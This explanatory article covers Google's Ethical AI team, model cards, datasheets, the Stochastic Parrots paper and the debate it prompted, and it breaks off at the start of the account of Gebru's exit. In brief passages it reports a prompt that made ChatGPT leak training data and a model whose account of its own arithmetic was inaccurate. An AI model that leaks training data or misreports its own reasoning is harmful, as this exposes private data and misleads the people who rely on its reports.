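# Google's Ethical AI team and the exits of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

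## The team and its methods, 2016 to 2020

The Ethical AI team was a small research group at Google that studied the social harms of machine learning, in which software learns a task from examples. Margaret Mitchell formed it in late 2017 and led it with Timnit Gebru from September 2018. Its most widely copied idea is the model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose, how its developers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. Many people outside the field first heard of the team when it lost both leaders. In late 2020, Google managers objected to a paper by Gebru, Mitchell and others on the risks of large language models, systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Gebru's employment ended that December. Google says she resigned, and she says Google fired her. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021.

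Mitchell had come from Microsoft, where she worked on an app that describes the world aloud to blind people. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that she noticed one system she was training described a pale-skinned figure as a "person" and a dark-skinned one as a "Black person". Another system captioned a picture of a burning oil depot "great view". She moved to Google in 2016 to work on such problems full time. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* reports that the team began when two colleagues who wanted to make Google's AI products more ethical asked her to manage them. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, credited Mitchell with its existence and said Google's leadership deserved very little of the credit.

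Gebru had designed audio circuits at Apple and earned a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford before she joined a Microsoft research group in 2017. Women who had worked at Google warned her about the company, and she hesitated to join until Mitchell offered to lead the team with her. The team was part of Google Brain, then Google's main machine-learning research lab. Both leaders reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran Brain researcher who worked under Jeff Dean, a co-founder of the lab. According to Simonite, the team had about a dozen people. Gebru and Mitchell persuaded executives to let them hire sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists, which was unusual at Google. The company had other teams working on what it called Responsible AI, but those stayed closer to its business priorities. From 2018 on, Gebru and Mitchell also complained to Dean about how Google treated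 women and Black staff.

### Fairness research and Gender Shades

Researchers on fairness in machine learning study whether systems that make predictions about people make more or worse mistakes about some groups than others. The subject had its own workshop from 2014. Its founders worried about institutions that let software help decide who gets a loan or who waits for trial in jail. At first they struggled to convince colleagues that there was much to discuss, because the common view was that algorithms, unlike people, weren't biased. Much of the early work consisted of writing mathematical definitions of equal treatment that a programmer could put into code.

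In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems that classify a person's gender from a photograph, measuring error rates separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. In two existing collections of test photographs, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so they assembled a new collection balanced by gender and skin type. The highest error rate for any system was 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

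A single accuracy figure would have hidden this, because if darker-skinned women make up 5% of a test set, an error rate of 34.7% on them adds less than two percentage points to the overall error rate. IBM and Microsoft were among the companies whose products failed the test, and Gebru was working for Microsoft at the time. Both companies responded contritely, and her lab put the press coverage on its homepage.

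The study appeared at the first meeting of the conference now called FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. The team also presented its papers on model cards and audits there, and in 2021 the conference published the paper that Google had objected to.

### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, wanted to make that kind of breakdown a routine part of releasing a model. Gebru was one of the nine authors, and they presented the paper in January 2019. They proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections:

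- Model details: who built the model, when, which version it is, what type it is, its licence, and where to send questions.
- Intended use: the uses and users that the developers had in mind, and the uses they consider out of scope.
- Factors: the groups of people, the instruments (a camera, say) and the environments (lighting) across which performance may vary.
- Metrics: the measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them, and any threshold at which a score turns into a decision.
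- Evaluation data: the datasets behind the test results, and why the developers picked them.
- Training data: the same information where the developers can give it, or at least how the data divide among groups.
- Quantitative analyses: results for each factor alone and for combinations, such as older women.
- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, foreseeable harms, and what the developers did about them.
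- Caveats and recommendations: groups that the tests missed, and further tests worth running.

The numbers in a model card depend on what counts as an error. For a model that labels photographs as "smiling" or "not smiling", the false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that it labels as smiling, or FP / (FP + TN), where FP is the number of false positives and TN the number of true negatives. The false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it labels as not smiling, or FN / (FN + TP). Mitchell and colleagues recommend two more measures, which group photographs by the model's label instead of by the actual expression. The false discovery rate is the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

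Which of these measures matters most depends on a person's role. People who run a surveillance system want few false negatives, because they don't want to miss anyone, while the people under surveillance have more reason to care about false positives. Some formal definitions of fairness require equality on these measures across groups. Equality of opportunity requires equal false negative rates, and equality of odds requires equal false positive rates as well.

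The paper's worked example is a smile detector trained and tested on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs whose annotators marked each face as male or female and as young or old, going by appearance. The card lists light uses, such as finding the smiling pictures in an album. It rules out judging emotion, because the annotators recorded what faces looked like, not what anyone felt. With the model's threshold for a smile set at 0.5, all four error rates fall between 4% and 14%. Men as a whole have a higher false negative rate than women, so the model misses a larger share of their smiles. Older men have a much higher false discovery rate than any other group, so a "smiling" label is more often wrong for them.

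That last result, a high false discovery rate for older men, could mean that the model reads their faces badly, that older men in the collection smile less, or both. For example, a model might have a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10% on each of two groups of 1,000 photographs. If 500 people in the first group smile, the model finds 450 of them and wrongly adds 25 others, so about 5% of its "smiling" labels are wrong. If only 300 smile in the second group, it finds 270 and wrongly adds 35, so over 11% are wrong. The false discovery rate more than doubles although the other two rates are the same for both groups, which is a good reason to print all four rates.

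Mitchell and colleagues suggest further training on pictures of older men and advise using the detector where finding a smile matters more than ruling one out. They also admit that the example card has a large gap. CelebA came without labels for race or skin type, so they could not test for the failure that Buolamwini and Gebru had exposed.

A second card covers a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. The team tested it on artificial sentences, swapping words for different identities into fixed templates. The first version did badly on sentences with the words "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", a problem users had already found. The fifth version did much better. Cards could help here because a developer who has to fill in the table before launch may find the problem before users do.

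The model card format does not prevent developers from choosing flattering tests. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on its author's honesty, and they thought it unlikely that anyone would soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. They wanted outside audits as well.

### Datasheets

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues did much of the work on *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) while Gebru was at Microsoft, before she joined Google, and circulated a first draft in March 2018. The idea of a datasheet came from electronics. At Apple, Gebru and her coworkers had studied a standard sheet for every component they considered using in a device, which listed its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. People in machine learning, by contrast, mostly took whatever data they could get.

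A skew in a dataset can pass through a model into a product, much as a small deviation in a capacitor may look harmless on the workbench but cause serious trouble in the finished circuit. The analogy is weaker when it comes to testing, because manufacturers test components against international standards and no such standards existed for datasets. A datasheet for a dataset consists mostly of what its creators report, and Gebru and colleagues say explicitly that it does not prove what the data contain.

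The questions fall into seven groups that follow the life of a dataset. The motivation questions cover why the makers created it and who paid. The composition questions cover what each item is, what is missing, and whether anyone could identify individuals from the data. The collection questions cover sampling, workers' pay, and whether the people in the data knew and agreed. The other four groups cover preprocessing, cleaning and labelling, including whether the makers kept the raw data; uses; distribution; and maintenance, including who corrects errors. The makers should read all the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans.

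Gebru and colleagues revised the questions for about a year, partly by trying them on product teams at two large American technology companies. An early version had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, but product teams tended to avoid it, so the researchers moved its questions into the sections on each stage of the work. They also took lawyers' advice to ask for the relevant facts instead of asking whether a dataset complied with regulations. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they opposed automating the process because they wanted the dataset's makers to stop and think.

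"Datasheets for Datasets" acknowledges that datasheets have drawbacks: they take time to write and may expose a company to legal risk. Many datasets are also scraped from websites, so their makers cannot ask the people in them for consent or find out who they are. The same problem applies to the text used to train language models.

### Internal audits

Cards and datasheets don't specify who should read them or what should happen next. Raji, Smart and colleagues tried to supply a procedure for this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). Deborah Raji was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, an organisation that develops shared practices for AI, and most of her co-authors, including Mitchell and Gebru, worked at Google. They began from the problem that outside audits like *Gender Shades* can usually examine only the outputs of a finished product, often after it has done harm. Employees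 can examine training data and unfinished models, and can raise objections before launch. The paper describes the audit process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

The framework, SMACTR, is named for its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper applies them to two invented clients of a fictional consultancy, one that wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and another that wants software to screen reports of child abuse.

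In scoping, the auditors examine the product's purpose and barely look at the system itself. The product team hands over its requirements and the ethical principles it claims to follow. The auditors then write an ethical review of the use and a social impact assessment, which sets out who could be harmed and how badly. The worst outcome is an annoyed or excluded customer for the photo booth, and a death or a needlessly separated family for the screening tool.

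During mapping, the auditors interview engineers and managers to find out who built what, then produce a map of the people involved and a report of the fieldwork. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering technique in which a team lists the foreseeable ways a design can fail and ranks them. A false positive from the screening tool burdens staff and may separate a family, while a false negative may leave a child in danger. The booth may fail people with autism or people from places where it isn't customary to smile for photographs.

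Next the auditors collect documents, including model cards and datasheets, and produce a checklist showing that everything is there. If a document is missing, they can make the product team write it or write it themselves. The datasheet for the smile detector shows that only 22.1% of the people in CelebA are over 46, which may contribute to the detector's errors on older men.

In the testing stage, the auditors try to break the system with inputs chosen to provoke the failures on their list. They record the results and draw up a chart that ranks each ethical risk by likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the principles they started from. This produces a final risk analysis, a repair plan that the engineers help to write, a file of the whole design history (a practice borrowed from the medical device industry) and a summary report. The photo booth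 can go ahead after retraining on more varied faces and with a consent screen, while the child-abuse tool may stall or end at this stage.

The procedure is sensible but has some major weaknesses, most of which Raji and colleagues point out. They don't say how a company should choose which systems to audit. They ask how close to equal the error rates must be before a system is acceptable, but leave others to set the number. The most important weakness is that internal auditors work for the organisation they audit and report to its leadership, which makes the decisions, so the audit can turn into reputation management.

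### Race, disability and Google's products

Simonite reports that some of the team's papers argued that the field should learn from critical race theory, which treats racism as built into institutions. Breaking down results by race in model cards posed a practical problem because it required labels. Mitchell and colleagues preferred that people label themselves. Failing that, they wanted a clear note in the dataset that the labels record how others saw them. Disability came up in the audit work, as with autism and the photo booth. In spring 2020, Gebru planned a study using public data from Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, to find out whether pedestrian detection varied with skin tone and how it handled people who use a wheelchair or a cane. Google's lawyers told the team to talk to Waymo first, and Bloomberg reported that the meetings went on for months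 before the researchers could proceed. Waymo said it wanted any conclusions to be reliable.

The team influenced some of Google's products, but not consistently. Gmail's Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails, would assume "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. A team member raised this informally with an engineer on the project, and after more conversations Google removed gendered pronouns from the feature. The team also helped persuade Google to sell only a narrow face-recognition service, which identified public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold services for almost any purpose. This cost Google potential revenue. On other occasions Mitchell wrote the code for a safeguard herself because no engineers were available, and team members told Bloomberg that colleagues resisted several of their recommendations. Gebru said that when she could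 not change something from inside, she sometimes published a paper so that outside attention would push Google to change it. Google researchers need approval from internal review before submitting a paper outside the company, and this could be slow for papers on these subjects. Google's first fairness paper waited for months, and Mitchell's first publication there, on smile detection across races and genders, required rounds of meetings with lawyers.

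### How model cards spread

Google's cloud division adopted model cards to tell customers such things as how its face detector performs on different kinds of images. The cards spread more widely on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues counted 74,970 model repositories there in October 2022, of which 32,111, or about 43%, had a card. The repositories with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

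| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47.0% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67.0% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9.0% |

Developers describe how they built a model far more readily than where it fails. Liang and colleagues found that even the evaluation sections tend to give one overall score, so the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues cared about most is often missing. Effort alone doesn't explain the shortage, since a Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation in about 40 minutes each. Downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with a control group.

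Almost all popular models now have a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards of very uneven quality for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on the site in January 2026. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), 12 of 18 popular cards had explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 cards. Those cards were hand-picked, while the earlier 15.4% came from a keyword search of 32,111, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Energy use is still rarely reported. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) converted the site's documentation into standard inventories and found a figure for energy consumption in only 19 of them.

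At the leading laboratories, the model card has become a safety report. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs system cards, a term that properly covers the product around a model as well as the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) explains that some risks arise only when a developer uses a model in a larger system. Google kept the name "model card". Researchers and governments now depend on these documents for facts they can't easily get elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites system cards for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a model card for Gemini 3 Pro, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) relies on Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish such reports for major new models, covering tests for dangerous capabilities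 as well as limitations, fairness and bias.

Although the model card began at Google, the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one. In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) contrasted the release with the White House pledge and similar promises Google had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google told them that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was coming. It published a short card on 16 April. According to *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a brief against the company by the campaign group PauseAI, Google added a mention of outside testers on 28 April without naming them.

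In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had been among the testers. Google has also said that the institute received the model only after the March release. Much of the dispute is about what counts as a release. Google had called the March version "experimental", though anyone could use it for free, and the letter asked the company to treat public access as deployment from then on. Other companies were no stricter. OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks late and declined to write a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

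## The Stochastic Parrots paper and the debate over its claims

The paper that Google objected to began in September 2020, when Gebru sent a private Twitter message to Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, asking whether she had written anything about the ethics of the new large language models. Bender had not, and the two decided to write a paper together. According to Simonite's account, quoted at length in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*, Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three others from her team. They had about a month before the FAccT deadline of 7 October. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) reviews existing research and contains no new experiments. Mitchell expected readers to find it boring.

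Accounts differ on how many people wrote the paper. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, written from a draft in December 2020, counted six authors, four of them at Google. Bender (2022), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a talk about the paper, names seven: Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major (the graduate student), Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. Simonite's account also adds up to seven. The lower count may leave out Gebru, who was no longer at Google by then. Without her, there are six authors, four of them at the company.

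The published version has only four names. Google had told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees, and it still did not allow those names when the final version was due on 22 January 2021, so Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson are not listed. Mitchell, who still worked at Google, appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Gebru could use her own name and listed her affiliation as Black in AI, a group she co-founded.

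The paper's subtitle asks whether language models can be too big. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, which Google announced about two years later, had 1.57 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes. Bender and colleagues argued that this growth used a lot of energy and money, relied on text nobody had examined, and drew researchers away from other approaches. They also warned that people would mistake the output for the words of someone who meant them.

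### Energy and money

The paper's best-known figure comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which estimated that developing one translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. The 2019 paper also estimated that a 0.1-point gain on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, cost about $150,000 in extra computing.

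Bender and colleagues were as concerned with who bears these burdens as with their size. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, to bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models. No one was building models of that size for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The financial cost also limits which researchers can take part.

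The 284 tonnes was an estimate for a neural architecture search, in which software tries out many possible designs, not for training a single model. For one ordinary training run of a comparable model, Strubell's team estimated 192 pounds (87 kilograms), over 3,000 times less. The Stochastic Parrots paper does not make this difference clear, and it wrongly attributes the search to Strubell's team. Google ran the search, and Strubell's team based its estimate on what Google had published.

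David Patterson, Jeff Dean and colleagues recalculated the figure in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (April 2021) and got 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than Strubell's team had estimated. One of them, David So, had led the original search, so they knew how it had been done. Strubell's team had assumed that the search tested every design at full size, but Google had used a small stand-in task, which accounts for a factor of about 19. Strubell's team had also assumed standard graphics chips in an average American data centre, but Google had used its own more efficient chips and data centres, which accounts for a further factor of nearly five.

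The same paper estimated the cost of training several well-known models:

| Training or search | Parameters | Electricity (MWh) | CO2 equivalent (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search, Strubell's estimate | – | 656 | 284 |
| Architecture search, Google's estimate | – | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| T5 (Google) | 11 billion | 86 | 47 |
| GShard (Google) | 600 billion | 24 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 1,287 | 552 |

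The estimate of 284 tonnes was far too high for the search, but training GPT-3, the kind of model the paper was about, emitted nearly twice as much by Google's own estimate. The table is stronger evidence against another of the paper's statements, that environmental impact scales with model size. GShard has over three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but training it took under 2% of the electricity, largely because only a small part of the network is active for any given word.

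The recalculation came out six months after Bender and colleagues submitted their paper, so they could not have cited it. Dean had complained in December 2020 that the paper ignored newer work on making language models more efficient, but MIT Technology Review found that even the draft mentioned several efforts to reduce the models' size and the computing they needed. The published version cites DistilBERT, a compressed BERT with 66 million parameters, along with methods for storing a model's numbers at lower precision, a workshop on efficient language processing and two tools for measuring energy use. It does not mention by name ELECTRA, a method that researchers at Stanford and Google published in early 2020, which roughly matched the best BERT-style models with under a quarter of the computing. A reviewer could reasonably have asked for a sentence or two on it.

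Efficiency has improved greatly since then, but total electricity use has still risen. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. At that rate, a billion prompts a day would use as much electricity in six days as training GPT-3 did. This bears out a less well-known point in the paper, that running a model may use far more energy in the long run than training it. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected this to more than double by 2030. AI accounts for part of that total and much of its growth.

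### Text from the web

Bender and colleagues argue that even a huge collection of web text doesn't represent everyone, because the range of voices narrows at every step. Young people and people in rich countries are online more. Harassment drives some groups off the large sites, and Twitter had suspended people who received death threats while leaving up the accounts that sent them. OpenAI built GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Among American Reddit users, 67% were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls.

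Filtering narrows the range further. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, used to train Switch-C, excludes any page containing one of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. This removes pornography, but also pages where LGBTQ people use some of the same words about themselves. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a filter to keep web pages that resembled those Reddit users had linked to, but nobody measured what else it removed.

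Models then learn the associations in the text that remains. The paper cites findings that BERT links phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and that bias against people in two marginalised groups is greater than the biases against each group would predict. It also warns of "value lock", in which a model keeps repeating older attitudes after a social movement has changed how people talk. Bender and colleagues thought that even large companies probably could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. That was too pessimistic, since the leading companies now release new models several times a year, though they don't train each one from scratch.

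"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended that dataset makers collect only as much data as they can afford to document, for example with datasheets. It used the term "documentation debt" for the alternative, in which a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. The problem persists. None of the leading companies has adopted the recommendation, and most disclose little about their best models' training data. In an interview with Satyanarayana (2026), published in *Timnit Gebru*, Gebru listed documentation among the basic practices that AI researchers fail to follow.

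In *A criticism of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"* (2021), the language-processing researcher Yoav Goldberg endorsed most of the paper but thought its focus on model size was misplaced. He argued that most of the harms don't depend on size, since a small model trained on the same kind of text would pick up the same prejudices. This is largely correct, although size does matter for documentation and privacy. Bender and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers extracted personal details from a language model's training data, and larger models leaked more. In 2023 another team got ChatGPT to reproduce thousands of passages from its training data by telling it to repeat a single word forever.

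Goldberg also objected that the paper takes a political position without presenting it as one. The authors want models to reflect language as it ought to be, but others may want them to reflect how people actually use it. For instance, software that detects abuse has to be trained on examples of it. The paper does say that any definition of acceptable language is political, but it gives little space to people who would choose a different definition.

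### The stochastic parrot

"Stochastic" means governed by probability. Bender and colleagues define a language model as a "system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely one form is to follow another but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Their main concern in this passage is how readers interpret the output. When people talk, they guess at what the other person knows and intends. They can't help doing the same with text from a machine, so they supply part of the coherence they see in it.

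Several of the paper's examples involve people acting on such text. Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. Other researchers had shown that GPT-3 could write as a conspiracy theorist, which would let extremists fill a message board with posts that seem to come from fellow believers. Later events have supported this part of the paper. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up, which they had believed were real because the citations looked right.

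"Stochastic Parrots" makes milder recommendations than its title suggests, and doesn't ask anyone to stop building large models. It recommends that researchers consider how much energy and money a project will take before they start, choose their data deliberately, and consult the people a system will affect, including those who will never use it. It also recommends a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that the project has failed and works out why. The paper notes that larger models might improve automatic captions for deaf people, and suggests looking for other ways to get the same benefit or marking synthetic text so that software can detect it. Its sternest language is about systems that imitate people, which it calls "a bright line in ethical AI development".

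### Do language models understand?

The definition of a stochastic parrot contains two claims that people often treat as one. The first, that a system trained only on text has no access to meaning, is mostly a matter of philosophy. Experiments can test the second, which is that such a system can only recombine what it has seen.

Bender had argued for the first claim before the paper, in a 2020 article with the linguist Alexander Koller that Weil calls "the octopus paper" in a profile of Bender for *New York* magazine. In its thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages by undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and begins to answer in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no idea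 what a bear or a stick is. Bender later used the example of someone who knows no Thai and is locked in a library of Thai books. That person could come to understand Thai only by using outside information, such as by finding the translation of a book they already know.

If meaning is a link between words and something outside language, the argument is hard to reject. No test score could refute it, because the octopus might answer every question correctly without ever having seen a stick. Critics reply that this definition is too strict, since much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, and text contains a lot of information about the world it describes. The argument also applies less well to current systems, most of which learn from images as well as text, and from people's ratings of their answers.

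The paper also says that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested something close to this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small network called Othello-GPT on about 20 million games of the board game Othello, each given only as a list of moves. The network never saw a board or the rules, but only about 0.01% of its suggested next moves were illegal. The researchers then left out of the training every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games. When tested on those games, the network still made illegal moves only about 0.02% of the time, which memorization can't explain.

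They then trained a second, simpler network to predict the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity, with an accuracy of about 98%. To test whether Othello-GPT actually used this information, they altered the activity to change one square on the internal board, and its suggested moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board. Othello-GPT had learned to represent the board from sequences of moves alone. But Othello is a very small world, and its moves determine the position exactly, while sentences don't fully determine the events they describe.

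In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic looked for similar structure in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by tracing its internal steps. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated a representation of Texas and then produced Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it picked a candidate for the last word of the second line before beginning that line. Anthropic is studying its own product, and it says the method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

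One result from the same study supports the paper's warning about readers. The model added 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the answer, working out the last digit separately, and combining the two. When it was asked how it had done the sum, its explanation was plausible but inaccurate, giving the textbook method of carrying the one.

The clearest evidence against the second claim comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Counterexamples, which can be found by luck, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A proof of an open problem can't be in the training data. It may consist of familiar steps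 in a new order, but so do most human proofs, and steps put together haphazardly would not form a valid proof.

Defenders of the paper can fairly answer that it defined a language model as a system trained to predict text. Developers now add a great deal of training that rewards correct answers, so the systems that prove theorems are not quite what the paper described. But on that defence, the phrase "stochastic parrot" no longer fits the products that people most often apply it to. The paper also raised the worry that research on large models was leading the field "down the garden path". That research has since advanced a long way, though nobody can know what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

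Bender still defends the second claim. She told TIME in 2023 that expecting a system to learn things absent from its training data meant "expecting magic". The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports a lecture in which she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball. She is right that training a model to predict text does not directly train it to tell the truth. But language models, unlike a Magic 8 ball, can prove theorems, and a system that answers hard questions correctly far more often than guessing would is not right by chance in any ordinary sense. In 2025 she debated the question with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had claimed in a 2023 paper to see "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* describes the event.

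### What the authors say now

The phrase soon became better known than the paper. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" days after the company released ChatGPT in late 2022. The American Dialect Society named "stochastic parrot" its AI-related word of the year for 2023. On 17 March 2023 the authors marked the paper's second anniversary with an online event. It drew about 3,300 people, according to *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023) by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. The event's reading list has 137 works.

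In her 2022 talk, Bender said the development of large models had not slowed since the paper. Her answer was "Yes, but…" on whether documentation had become more common and whether people were more aware of the risks. Her later work is mostly about language. In August 2025, Bender, Costello and colleagues published an interview on how careless metaphors, and talk of machines as if they were people, can hide the harm they do. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) advises describing a system by what people build or use it to do. This advice is useful even to someone who thinks the models do understand, because it keeps responsibility with the people who run them.

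In *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the passage that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot", Salvaggio (2026) calls the phrase "an increasingly contested analogy" and notes that Bender and Mitchell both published updates in 2026. Mitchell's is titled *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. The original paper applied the phrase only to language models, which are one kind of AI.

Gebru still makes most of the paper's arguments. In August 2026, she said in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and that Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male". That October, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that company leaders were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent to avoid regulation. In Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she tells reporters that "magical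 machine gods don't exist". The evidence for her point about web text has held up well. The systems still make mistakes, sometimes basic ones, but they also settle problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, so "faulty" and "unreliable" no longer describe them adequately.

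## The dispute and the two exits, November 2020 to February 2021

Gebru and Mitchell had been at odds with Google's leaders for about two years before managers objected to the Stochastic Parrots paper. In November 2018, two months after she joined, Gebru walked out with thousands of other employees over the company's treatment of women. The New York Times had just reported that Google paid $90 million in severance to an executive accused of sexual harassment. Gebru then complained on an internal mailing list, Brain Women and Allies, about "toxic men" and the lack of women in senior positions, which led to a meeting with Dean and someone from human resources. Simonite reports that at a later meeting Mitchell told Dean she had missed promotions and raises because performance reviews unfairly called her uncollaborative. Gebru said a man with less experience had joined at a more senior level.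 Google promoted Gebru, and Dean let Mitchell change supervisors.

In 2019 Gebru, Mitchell and two colleagues circulated a document saying that people at Google treated women as "punching bags" and that senior managers dismissed complaints about inequality as "temper tantrums". Gebru and another woman also warned Dean about a male researcher who had previously faced accusations of sexual harassment. According to Simonite, managers did not appear to act until several people at Google accused him too. After he left, his lawyers accused the two women of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised them to hire their own. Google has said it began investigating as soon as it received reports about him.

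Some colleagues found Gebru too confrontational. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm", and cited an argument on a mailing list in the summer of 2020. A man had praised a new text generator, and Gebru replied that such systems could produce racist and sexist language. When others carried on without mentioning her reply, she told them that ignoring women in this way was a common and toxic pattern. She agrees that the argument became heated but says it was productive. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that when she was trying to become a manager, Bengio had to ask her, on behalf of others, whether she knew that Google could fire her.

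That June she also argued in public with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. PULSE, a program from Duke University that produces a sharp face from a blurred one, had turned a low-resolution picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. LeCun wrote on Twitter that the network had done this because it had learned mainly from pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Synced (2020) quotes Gebru's reply that she was "sick of this framing". As The Gradient explains, she objected to the idea that bias comes only from data. LeCun's explanation probably accounts for much of the error, but people also choose the data, decide which tests to run and release the system, and Gebru's work on datasheets and model cards was largely about those choices.

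Google was already facing accusations that it punished employees who spoke up. Meredith Whittaker, an organiser of the 2018 walkout, said that Google had told her to abandon her work on AI ethics, according to the AI Now Institute, which she co-founded. On 2 December 2020, the day Gebru's employment ended, the US agency that enforces workers' right to organise, the National Labor Relations Board, filed a complaint against Google, which is a formal accusation and not a ruling. *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges* (Abril, 2020) reports that the board accused Google of spying on several workers and firing two of them, Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers, to discourage activism. Google said that it had fired them for breaking its data security policies. KQED's *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize* quotes the company calling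 their actions "an unacceptable breach of a trusted responsibility".

### The order to withdraw the paper

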